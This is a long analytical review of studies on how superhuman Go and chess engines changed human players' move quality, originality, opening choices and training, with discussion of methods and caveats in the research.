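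Choi and colleagues also compared Japan with China and South Korea, where professionals had more contact with the new engines. AlphaGo played no match in Japan, and an expert told the researchers that adoption was slower there partly because the Japanese regard Go as an art form. On Google's index of search interest, AlphaGo scored 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan, though the index is a poor guide to China, where the government blocks Google. Move quality rose significantly more in China and South Korea than in Japan. This supports the age comparison, but the countries differ in many other ways, including how they train young players.

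### Is an engine a fair judge?

Both studies used an engine to judge the quality of moves, and by the end of the period the players were studying with engines of the same kind. Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, the same program that South Korea's national team trained with. The scores may therefore have risen because the players' moves became more like an engine's, whether or not they became better.

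Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but the engine gives one a win rate of 52.0% and the other 51.2%. If professionals used to play each half the time, their choices averaged 0.4 percentage points below the engine's top move. Once they all play the higher-rated move, that gap falls to zero, even though their chances of winning haven't improved. The gains in both studies average less than one percentage point per move, so small biases like this in the engine's ratings could account for a good part of them.

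An engine's correct evaluation can also be unhelpful to a person, because the engine's win rates assume engine-like play from both sides. A move that it rates half a point higher may lead to a position that people handle worse.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to find errors in recent games. They acknowledge that KataGo may favour engines of similar design over people, and that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead neural networks like KataGo's.

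Two separate programs gave similar estimates of the improvement, about 0.6 points over 60 moves with KataGo and 0.76 over 30 moves with Leela Zero, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of either program. But both engines learned by playing against themselves and search in much the same way, so they may share biases.

A more useful question is whether an engine's scores predict who wins games between people. Shin, Kim and Kim used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. Over the first 150 moves of each game, the average gap was 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers.

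Part of this difference follows from arithmetic. A player's win rate falls with each of their own mistakes and rises with each of the opponent's, so any engine that correctly evaluates who is ahead at move 150 will have found more mistakes by the losing side. Still, a difference of 0.45 percentage points over 75 moves each adds up to about 34 points, which from an even start would give the eventual winner an average win rate of about 84%. The engine's evaluations are clearly related to the results of human games, though this check covers much more than the opening.

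The paper's other check is less helpful because it shows that the measure can detect engine moves, when the objection is that it might detect little else. A 13-year-old professional later admitted to secretly using an engine in an online tournament game in September 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves of that game was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games.

Choi and colleagues provide a better test because they studied the opening itself. When a player's average gap over the first 30 moves was one point smaller, the player was 2.6 percentage points more likely to win, after controlling for both players' identities and rankings. If the engine's scores reflected only taste, smaller gaps should not go with more wins.

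The same figure shows that the opening has little effect on who wins. By the engine's estimate, one point on each of 15 moves should be worth 15 points, but only about a sixth of that advantage remained in games between people, presumably because both sides made enough mistakes later to overturn most early leads. At that rate, the average improvement of 0.756 points would raise a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 52% against an equal opponent who had not improved.

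The rankings also suggest that opening accuracy is a small part of what separates the best players from the rest. Players a hundred places apart differed by less than 0.1 points in opening quality, so the gain after February 2017 was larger than the usual difference between professionals 750 places apart, yet ordinary professionals did not become champions. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a tournament player's critique of the 2023 study, argues from experience that a typical game calls for no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that these matter less on average than later ones.

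Game results measure playing strength without needing a judge to rate the moves. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019, so their advantage grew from about 22 Elo points to about 60. We would expect this increase if the younger players, who learned more from engines, also became stronger.

Ageing could also produce this result. Choi and colleagues split players into the two groups by their age in February 2017. Between 2015 and 2019, a 17-year-old turned 21 and a 45-year-old turned 49, so the younger group might well have gained ground without any engines. In the shogi study, winning rates declined with age in all three periods, including the one before information technology.

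After Choi and colleagues adjust for rankings and other differences, the younger players' gain shrinks to 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves account for only about a fifth of that. The rest could come from better play later in the game, or from ageing that the yearly rankings don't capture. These results are consistent with real learning but don't prove it on their own. The link between opening quality and winning is stronger evidence that the improvement was more than conformity.

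### What remains uncertain

Nobody can say exactly how much of the 0.756-point improvement came from engines, because free engines reached professionals everywhere at almost the same time and no large group went without them. The closest thing to a comparison group is a small number of Korean players who were away on military service, and their moves did not improve.

Engines are by far the most likely explanation for the improvement. Any other cause would have to explain why a 66-year plateau ended in about 2017, and why the improvement was greater among young players than old ones and greater in China and South Korea than in Japan. But engines could have helped some players indirectly. A professional who never ran Leela Zero could still learn a new opening from a colleague who had studied it, or by losing to an opponent who played it. If many older players improved this way, the comparison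 by age misses that part of the effect.

The move-quality data also stop early, in 2019 for Choi and colleagues and in 2021 for Shin and colleagues. Cerioli and colleagues follow professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period, but they measure style rather than quality. Their measure, tension, describes how much the outcome in each part of the board depends on the other parts. They place an extra stone at random, see how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changes, and repeat this many times. Areas whose forecasts change together count as linked, and tension is high when many areas are strongly linked.

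Tension was stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Move quality may have followed a different course. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, so a rise doesn't prove that play improved, and professional style was already changing eight years before the quality index changed. If move quality did follow the same course as tension, most of the improvement came in the first few years.

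Cerioli and colleagues also counted errors in 200 games played since 2016. While the result was still open, 4.4% of professionals' moves lost more than three points of territory, though almost none of these errors came in the first 40 moves. The rate for engines from computer tournaments was 2.1%. There is no matching figure for professionals before 2016, so these rates measure the remaining gap between professionals and engines but not how much professionals have improved.

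The most recent evidence is a 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Lantz, in *go lives*, reports that Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) adds that Shin had more time than the engine, and that the match was meant to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help. The evidence comes from the results of whole games rather than an engine's ratings of moves, but three games are very few. A player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win at least two about 16% of the time. KataGo did not exist before 2019, so there is no way to know how a 2015 champion would have done with the same handicap.

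## Did Go players copy the engines or find new moves of their own?

Professionals' moves improved after 2017, but a quality score can't show whether a player understands a position better or remembers what an engine played there. Shin and colleagues tried to find out by measuring how original the players' moves were and by testing directly for memorisation. They concluded that players did more than memorise. This conclusion is well supported for complete sequences of moves, but less so for the short corner patterns from which players build an opening.

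### Players left the record earlier

Most games begin with moves that someone has played before. Sooner or later one move makes the sequence different from every earlier game in the database, and Shin and colleagues call this the novel move. Their Novelty Index is

60 − (number of the novel move),

where 60 is the last move they examined. If the first nine moves repeat an old game and the tenth does not, the index is 50. If the players leave the record at move 7, it is 53.

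The index tends to fall over time because every game adds sequences that no longer count as new, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. A newspaper report in the thread *AI makes humans better* put the share of games with "innovative strategies" at 62% in 2016 and 88% in 2018. The newspaper must have used a different definition, since 99% of openings are new by move 21.

To see whether the new moves were any good, Shin and colleagues fitted a model to all 5.86 million moves. Adjusting for the player and the move number, it estimates the quality of a move as

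0.598 × (after AI) − 0.608 × (novel) + 0.515 × (after AI and novel),

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the move and 0 if it doesn't. The units are percentage points of win rate. The table works out the four cases, taking an ordinary move before AI as zero.

| Kind of move | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
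| Novel minus ordinary | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Before engines, a move not found in earlier recorded games was usually a small mistake, about 0.6 points worse than an ordinary move. Afterwards, novel moves were still worse, but by only 0.09 points.

A contributor to the same thread suggests why engines might have this effect. Players who tried a new idea and lost used to have trouble telling whether the idea or a later mistake was to blame. With an engine they can find out within minutes, so they can test many ideas in private and play only the sound ones in tournaments.

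The novel moves themselves account for only about 3% of the total improvement, although the paper's title links the improvement to greater novelty. Their gain was larger, at 1.113 points, but each game has only one such move, so they make up about a sixtieth of the sample. A new move might still help indirectly, by leading to positions that players handle better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

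### Tests for memorisation

If professionals had only memorised engine moves, the improvement should disappear when those moves are removed from the data. Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice and found a similar rise in the quality of the remaining 60%, so more frequent matches can't be the whole explanation. But some of the remaining moves could still have been memorised, since a player might have remembered a move that Leela Zero preferred and KataGo didn't, or an engine's second-best candidate.

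Later moves provide another test, because after move 20 nearly every game has reached a sequence with no precedent, so nobody can have memorised the right reply. Shin and colleagues divided the 60 moves into sets of ten and found that quality had risen in each set up to move 50, but they reported no rise for moves 51 to 60. This is good evidence that players were not reciting whole games.

However, a board position can be new even when each of its corners is familiar. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, called *joseki*, and most games open with play in several corners. Someone who knows ten sequences for each of the four corners can combine them in 10,000 ways, even before counting the order in which the corners are played. If each sequence lasts eight moves, the first 32 moves of a game could all come from memory and still produce a position that nobody has seen before.

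Shin and colleagues also examined replies to an opponent who leaves the engine's line. For example, if Black and White both start with the engine's choice but Black's second move is different, White can't answer from the memorised line. These replies improved too, so the improvement wasn't limited to memorised lines. But players could have looked up some of the replies beforehand. If professionals matched the engine 40% of the time from the start, most games would leave its line within three moves, when positions are still common enough to study at home.

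The last two tests concern novelty. Shin and colleagues recalculated the index using only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it still rose. They then had an engine play itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the database as if the games had taken place just before AlphaGo. Any sequence that a professional had copied from those games would no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

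At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves are about 10,000 games, a small sample of what engines might play. Professionals also study their own games with an engine, and a move they learn that way may not appear in any game between two engines. The test therefore rules out that players copied common engine openings from the first move on, but not that they used an engine's idea in an opening that people had chosen.

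### Signs of copying

Choi and colleagues measured how often professionals played the engine's first choice. Over the first 30 moves of a game, this rate was flat until February 2017 and then rose. Because the professionals were playing unaided, they must have either remembered these moves or worked them out.

The results by age hint at some copying. After the release, younger players' rate of matching the engine's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did. The difference was 2.5 points for playing any of the engine's top three moves and 1.8 for any of its top five. So only 1.8 of the 3.1 points came from giving up moves outside the engine's top five, and the other 1.3 came from replacing its second to fifth choices with its first. Better judgment should mostly eliminate poor moves, whereas memorising the engine's choices would also lead players to favour its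 first choice over moves that are nearly as good. However, players with better judgment would also find the best move more often.

Matches with the engine's moves also increased most in the part of the game where memory is most useful. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large dataset of professional games, reports that after 2016 agreement with the engine grew very strongly in the first 50 moves of a game and much less in later moves.

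The gains in quality were also concentrated in the opening. Choi and colleagues found that the younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. Since the first 180 moves include the first 30, the advantage over moves 31 to 180 must have been very small. If the figures are simple averages, it was about 0.02 points a move, a tenth of the advantage in the opening.

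Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied whole games by Korean professionals. The quality of each player's first 50 moves improved, but the quality of moves 51 to 140 did not. Players had plenty of room to improve in the middle of the game, since the gap between their play and the engine's was widest at each player's moves 31 to 60.

These figures are weaker evidence of pure copying than they seem. Each player's first 50 moves are the first 100 of the game, well beyond any standard corner pattern. If the improvement extends that far, players must have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions. But the 2023 study reports gains only up to move 50 of the game, and the two studies used different engines and different groups of players, so it is still uncertain how far the improvement extended.

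Players' gains could fade after the opening even if they weren't copying the engines. Opening positions recur, so a lesson from one game applies to the next, while a fight in the middle of the board may never happen again. Choi and colleagues add that players face the most uncertainty when the board is nearly empty. Players had relied most on convention at that stage, so an engine could correct them most there.

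Some evidence suggests that professionals' style has also changed beyond the opening. Cerioli and colleagues found that the higher tension of professional games since 2016 persisted through the middle of the game, where nobody can play from memory, and that it brought professionals closer to Leela Zero. Professionals don't seem to have done this by copying where engines place their stones. Engines in computer tournaments tended to play far from the previous move and from enemy stones, while modern professionals play slightly closer to both than their predecessors did. But tension was already rising before AlphaGo, so superhuman engines can explain only part of the increase.

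### Did openings become more alike?

The early 3-3 invasion is the best-known of the new opening moves. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. An opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and take the corner, but the defender then gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals used to think that early in the game the wall was worth more than the corner. AlphaGo invaded early and left out some of the moves that normally followed. DeepMind (2017) explained that playing this way secured territory, kept the corner unsettled and gave the defender only moderate influence. By April 2017, six months before Leela Zero came out, at least one professional had tried the early invasion in an official game.

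*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the team behind the move-quality study, examines corner patterns in 52,507 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. Each pattern is the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought. One measure is a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns. The index is 0.005 if 200 patterns are equally common and 0.05 if 20 are.

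| Corner patterns | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Concentration index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Equally common patterns that would give this index | 200 | 20 |
| Share of the most popular new pattern | about 0% | up to 18.7% |

The shares had been stable for almost 15 years, so the timing of the change is strong evidence that engines caused it. Professionals also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, as expected if they knew the patterns before the game.

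Players in the top tenth of the rankings converged the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns they started, compared with 52.6% in the bottom tenth. Converging must have taken more than copying, which the weakest professionals could have done as well as the strongest. *The dual edges of AI* attributes the difference to understanding, because an engine doesn't explain its moves and a pattern is useful only to a player who knows how to continue from it. Top players may also prepare more thoroughly.

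Over a longer period, the changes since AlphaGo look modest. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games people played from 1600 to 2024. Opening diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared. Players experimented far more radically in the 1930s, though most of those experiments later died out.

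Opening diversity was highest in the early 1980s, when professionals formed many small groups that played mainly among themselves. It declined as these groups merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) uses this history to warn against blaming AI for a convergence that was already under way. The warning is sound for the first two moves, but the corner patterns did not begin to converge until engines arrived.

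Engines gave every professional the same authority to consult on every move, but Go players had followed authorities before. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening. Beheim found that professionals dropped the move soon afterwards, even though it had a respectable winning record.

### How both results can be true

Games can be both novel and similar to each other. The Novelty Index compares a game with all earlier games, while the concentration index compares games from the same year with each other. If most professionals replace their old corner patterns with the same few new ones, their games differ from earlier games but resemble each other.

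The early 3-3 invasion shows how this could work, though neither study measured its effect. If an opening would otherwise have followed old games until the fifteenth move, a player who departs from them by invading on the seventh raises the Novelty Index by eight. Hundreds of professionals can copy the same corner moves and still produce new whole-board sequences, because the stones in the other three corners differ.

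This effect should fade as the new combinations enter the record, which would fit the brief burst of change that Beheim found around 2018. Overall, the evidence suggests that professionals took many of their new corner patterns from engines and had to use their own judgment to combine them and choose the moves that followed.

### How professionals train now

Go professionals describe a good deal of deliberate copying. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* summarises a February 2026 MIT Technology Review feature reported from the Korean Go association in Seoul. Players there train by reproducing the engine's moves as closely as they can, rather than developing their own philosophy. Shin Jin-seo said in 2021 that replaying games and discussing the mistakes with other players had become almost meaningless, because the engine gives the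 win rate for each move.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin matches the engine's choice more than 37% of the time. This is weak evidence of copying, because professionals as a group matched KataGo about as often in the 1950–2021 data, most of which predates superhuman engines. Strong players often agree with an engine because a position has one obvious move, so only a rise in the rate suggests that they are learning from it.

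Many players say the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to an engine's suggestions, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). This was not literally true of most games up to 2019, when professionals' opening moves were still weaker than the engine's. The gap may have narrowed since. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, complained in 2021 that seeing the same openings over and over was "very tiring and painful to watch".

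Not everyone in the Go world agrees that engines have narrowed the game. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* suggests that engines may have made more styles playable, citing *sanrensei*, an opening with three stones in a row along one side, which turned out to be surprisingly viable. Both views could be right, since an engine may show that an unusual opening barely reduces a player's chance of winning while most professionals still choose the one it rates highest.

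After losing to AlphaGo in 2016, Lee Sedol said it had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right. He concluded that he had to study more. He retired three years later. In the 2026 article, he says that Go "has become a mind sport" and that players before AI were looking for something greater.

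## What did players need to see before they could learn from a machine?

Go professionals now train by running an engine on their own games, but for about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, they had only records of its games to study. The professionals' moves hardly improved during that year. In their 2021 study of Korean professionals, Shin and colleagues concluded that players learn little from a machine's moves unless they can also see its reasoning. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but an engine also lets players test their own moves, which may have mattered more.

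### Weaker programs and AlphaGo's games

Professionals could buy Go programs well before AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' moves after one of these programs, Crazy Stone, was released in 2015. They conclude that a program had to be stronger than the professionals to help them, and that practice against a program does not explain their improvement after 2017.

This is weak evidence, because professionals had little reason to practise with Crazy Stone. The best humans were about 1,800 Elo points stronger, and with that gap they should lose about one game in 30,000. The result doesn't show what effect a program only slightly weaker than a professional would have had.

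AlphaGo's moves were good enough to learn from, but until Leela Zero was released in October 2017, players who met to discuss AlphaGo could only guess at the purpose of its moves and what it would have played next. Shin and colleagues compared professionals' moves with an engine's over three periods: from January 2014 to the Lee match, from then until Leela Zero's release, and from then until March 2020. Across 1.3 million moves, the gap between the professionals' choices and the engine's shrank very slightly after AlphaGo and markedly after Leela Zero.

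Before Leela Zero, players also had only a limited number of superhuman games to discuss, whereas Leela Zero would analyse as many positions as a player entered. Players after October 2017 therefore had both win rates and far more superhuman moves to study, and comparing them with earlier players can't separate the effects of the two. Professionals did learn something from the game records alone, since the early 3-3 invasion appeared in official games before Leela Zero came out.

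### Two dates for one improvement

Choi and colleagues date the improvement earlier, to February 2017. This seems to contradict Shin and colleagues, who saw little change in a period that includes the next eight months.

The two results conflict less than their dates suggest. In the formula that Choi and colleagues fitted, the gain is only 0.15 to 0.27 percentage points in the spring and summer of 2017, compared with 1.31 at the end of 2019. Shin and colleagues' middle period lasted 19 months, and only the last eight came after February 2017. A gain of about 0.2 points in those eight months averages 0.09 points over the whole period, which would hardly show on a graph where the usual gap is about 3.5. By the same formula, about four-fifths of the improvement came after Leela Zero, though this estimate is rough because the formula assumes a steady climb.

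An early gain wouldn't show what players needed to see, either, because they could have learned from the updated Leela, which they could run themselves, or from the games AlphaGo had played online against leading professionals that winter. If they learned from the online games, they learned more from moves alone than Shin and colleagues suggest.

### Players on military service

South Korea requires young men to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, which gave Shin and colleagues a group of professionals without engines. They used official service records to separate players who were serving, and who therefore had no access for at least six months, from everyone else. For each group they fitted the model

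average gap = player's usual level + effect of the month + error,

using each player's first 50 moves in a game. The first term allows for the fact that different people play in different months.

The gap was significantly smaller in most months after Leela Zero's release for players with access to engines, but only in April 2018 for the conscripts. Shin and colleagues say a further test that directly compares the two groups' changes supports their conclusion.

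The monthly results for conscripts must be very noisy, since they could enter at most one tournament a month. In Choi and colleagues' data, a player's average gap in a single game has a standard deviation of 1.07 points. If ten conscripts (an invented number) each played one game in a month, chance could easily move their average up or down by 0.7 points. That is almost as large as the full improvement Choi and colleagues found, so a real gain among conscripts could have gone undetected in most months.

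Conscripts also practised less than other professionals. This can't be the whole explanation, because conscripts also practised less before October 2017, when the two groups showed no clear difference in trend. But new openings take time to learn, and conscripts lacked both the time and a powerful computer. They were also away from colleagues who could have passed on their own discoveries.

Even if the difference is real, it shows only that access to engines helped. The conscripts couldn't see an engine's moves, win rates or main lines, or use one to try alternatives. Finding out whether the help came from the win rates and main lines would require comparing players who had a full engine with players who saw only the engine's chosen moves.

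### Reasons or replies?

Leela Zero displays win rates, which evaluate positions, and main lines, which predict the moves to come. Shin and colleagues describe these as its reasoning process, but neither includes the kind of reason a teacher would give, such as that a group of stones is too weak to leave alone.

An engine's main line can help a player work out the reason for a move. Suppose AlphaGo leaves a corner undefended. A professional who has only the game record can only guess why, because the record doesn't include what would have happened after a different move. Using Leela Zero, the professional can try the defensive move and see the win rate fall from, say, 52% to 46%, with a main line in which the opponent takes a large area elsewhere. If the player suspects that this threat is the whole reason, they can change the position to remove it and see whether defending the corner becomes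 the best move.

On this reading, professionals gained the ability in 2017 to try their own moves and get an immediate reply. This explains the timing as well as Shin and colleagues' account does, and it fits how Shin Jin-seo trains. He uses the engine to judge moves that people have chosen, which he could not do with any collection of AlphaGo's games.

Early chess computers gave only a single move, yet they helped weaker players as sparring partners, which offers some support for the idea that players can learn from a machine's replies alone. But replies can't be enough for a professional unless they come from a stronger program, since Crazy Stone, a Go program weaker than professionals, also replied to every move.

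### Teaching grandmasters with selected examples

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the neural network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess engine, for ideas that do not appear in human games. They then tried to teach these ideas to four of the world's best players through examples (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero's network converts each position into long lists of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers the researchers used, before it produces a move. The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something it learned late in training. For each one they took the line that AlphaZero's search had chosen and several lines it had rejected. They then looked for a set of weights v such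 that, at every step t,

v · z(chosen line, t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, t),

where z is the list of numbers for the position reached at that step, and v · z is their weighted sum. Among the weights that meet this condition, leaving aside the trivial case where all are zero, they wanted the set with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. If the list had only two numbers, and the chosen line always gave (3, 1) while the rejected line gave (1, 2), the weights (1, 0) would be enough, because 3 is greater than 1.

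Schut and colleagues call such a set of weights a concept. When a plan seemed to work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They then collected examples of the concept from other positions in which the same weights separated the chosen line from a rejected one.

Most concepts were useless for teaching, and fewer than 2% passed the researchers' two tests. For the first test, the researchers took an early copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of a concept's examples, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then kept only those they could reconstruct more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

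*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to find the best move without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's choice and its main lines. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. No one ever told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

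| Grandmaster | AlphaZero's move found before | Found after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes in the table are calculated from the counts. The paper reports a change of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players found 25% of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson and 47% after it.

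Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with that split the standard error can't be below about 0.3. The gain is unlikely to be pure luck, but it is much less certain than the reported error implies.

The larger difficulty is that the experiment had no control group. No players solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, or saw answers to unrelated puzzles instead. The grandmasters may simply have realised that the puzzles had surprising answers, and looked harder for odd moves the second time. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, but think it less likely with elite players, who look for such moves anyway. They did include a comparison for the early copy of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions than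 from examples of a concept.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

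Another concept involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected the correct pawn move because Black could reply with a rook and keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn. In the later puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure, so the scores may understate how many of AlphaZero's ideas they had noticed.

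If the improvement was real, players can learn from an engine's main lines without trying their own moves against it, as long as someone selects the examples well. The grandmasters could not see how AlphaZero would reply to their own moves, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding this in future work. They measured only whether players chose AlphaZero's move in similar positions. Testing whether the lesson improved anyone's results would need many more games.

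### Perfect tables without explanations

Since the 1980s, players have had a source better than any engine for chess positions with only a few pieces left. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes how a computer can work backwards from the end of the game through every possible position and store the correct result of each in a table. The tables at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, where Donald Michie directed research, recorded whether White could win and in how many moves. A player can find the best move by comparing the entries for the position each legal move would produce. The entries give the correct result for any move but don't explain the reason for it.

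In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs used such a table to show that two bishops can always beat a knight, even against a defensive set-up that the textbooks had considered safe. A. J. Roycroft, the editor of a magazine on endgames, studied the ending with the table, and Michie's group later tested him. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar and reports that he achieved only partial mastery. He still learned enough to describe one long win in five phases, and his magazine published detailed accounts of how to play the ending. He attributed what he learned to "prolonged interaction" with the table.

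Michie's group asked whether Roycroft had mastered the ending, a harder standard than that of the Go studies, which asked whether players had improved. His result seems much worse than the Go professionals', but they have not mastered the opening by an engine's standard either. His case therefore suggests that an expert can learn a good deal by questioning a machine that never explains itself, though it is the experience of one unusually dedicated man.

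Michie's group next studied the ending of queen against two bishops. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, the longest in the table with best play by both sides, and asked them to divide it into phases and describe any principles they could see. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie suggest that the problem's complexity awed the others. Busy grandmasters may also have ignored a request for difficult work. Those who tried had only one line to study, without the table that Roycroft could consult.

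Michie hoped that computers could explain these tables by compressing them into short rules that people could read. Michie and Bratko (1987) published ideas on the subject that grew out of studying the ending with two bishops against a knight. The approach had already worked on a simpler problem, diagnosing soybean diseases. Michie recounts that a program derived rules from 307 diagnosed plants and then classified more than 99% of 376 new ones correctly. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in these diseases, were right for 83%, and for 93% after he improved them. Jacobsen then adopted the program's rules for his own reference.

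Chess endings were much harder to compress. Earlier programs needed an expert to specify which features of a position to consider, and no expert knew which features mattered in the hardest endings. The group's newer program, CIGOL, could invent its own features. By December 1988 the researchers were testing it on the far easier task of recognising illegal positions with a king and rook against a king. Given two positions in which the kings stood too close together, it proposed a relation between neighbouring rows of the board, which the user named "adjacent". The researchers planned to see whether teenagers who had never played chess could learn the same task from examples. They had not yet produced rules for an ending too hard for grandmasters, so they could not test whether such rules would help.

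## Did the best chess players improve in the same way?

Top chess players made better moves in the 2010s than in the 1980s, but they improved gradually, and neural-network engines brought no visible jump like the one in Go. But chess records let researchers see which players a machine of a given strength could help, because home chess computers took about twenty years to get from amateur to grandmaster strength.

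### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) covers more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers starting in 1977. Soviet players mostly had to wait until 1989, because nobody in the Soviet bloc made a competitive model and a Western trade embargo kept foreign ones out. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and lost their advantage after 1989.

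The model for each player's rating in a given year is

rating = player's usual level + β × access + effect of age + effect of the year,

where access is 1 if players in that region could buy a chess computer that year and 0 if they couldn't. The year effect removes anything that changed in both regions at once, which leaves β as the gain from access. Gaessler and Piezunka estimate it at 11 Elo points, with a standard error of 3. By the Elo formula, 11 points raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

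The timing is consistent with computers helping players improve. Soviet and Western players followed the same trend before 1977, Western players moved ahead while only they had computers, and the gap closed after 1989. Soviet players also became freer to travel to Western tournaments around 1989, which could explain some of their catching up, but not why the West had pulled ahead.

Players who lived where shops sold chess computers gained an average of 11 points from it, including those who didn't own one. In a 1987 survey, about 1.5 million of an estimated 9 million West German chess players owned a chess computer. Tournament players were probably more likely to buy one. If half of the tournament players trained with a computer and only that half improved, they would have gained 22 points on average.

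Early chess computers hardly varied their opening moves as White, so their owners usually played White against them. If this practice helped, players should have improved more with White. After computers arrived, players' average loss per move fell by 0.71 centipawns with White and 0.38 with Black. Only the improvement with White was statistically significant, but the difference between the two improvements could still be due to chance.

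Only players weaker than the best computer on sale that year benefited. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that a sparring partner teaches by making replies the player did not foresee, and a weaker opponent makes few of those. To test this, they reran the analysis as if the computers were 250 or 500 points stronger than they were, which wrongly counted some players who were stronger than the computers among those who should benefit. The estimated effect shrank considerably. Crazy Stone's failure to help Go professionals fits this pattern.

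The computers seem to have replaced human practice partners. Access to them helped players about a quarter less where chess events were one standard deviation more common, and players with access entered fewer tournaments.

Chess computers were not a perfect replacement for human training partners. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth by centipawns lost. In games between Western and Soviet players, an opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers and by 29.6 points for players with access. A computer doesn't tire or lose concentration, so practising against one gives little training in spotting a sudden human oversight. The disadvantage was small, since players with access kept more than nine-tenths of the benefit and still won more often overall. Part of the difference may have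 arisen because these players already won more of the games in which nobody blundered, so an opponent's blunder had less room to raise their chance of winning.

### World champions and the 1990s

Early home computers were too weak to help the world's best players. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, compared each move by world champions and their opponents with an engine's choice, across more than 24,000 games. The games date from 1890 to 2014 and contain over 1.6 million moves, according to the science news service Scimex. Performance improved throughout the twentieth century. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that it rose sharply in the 1990s, as chess enthusiasts gained access to computer programs that gave them stronger opponents.

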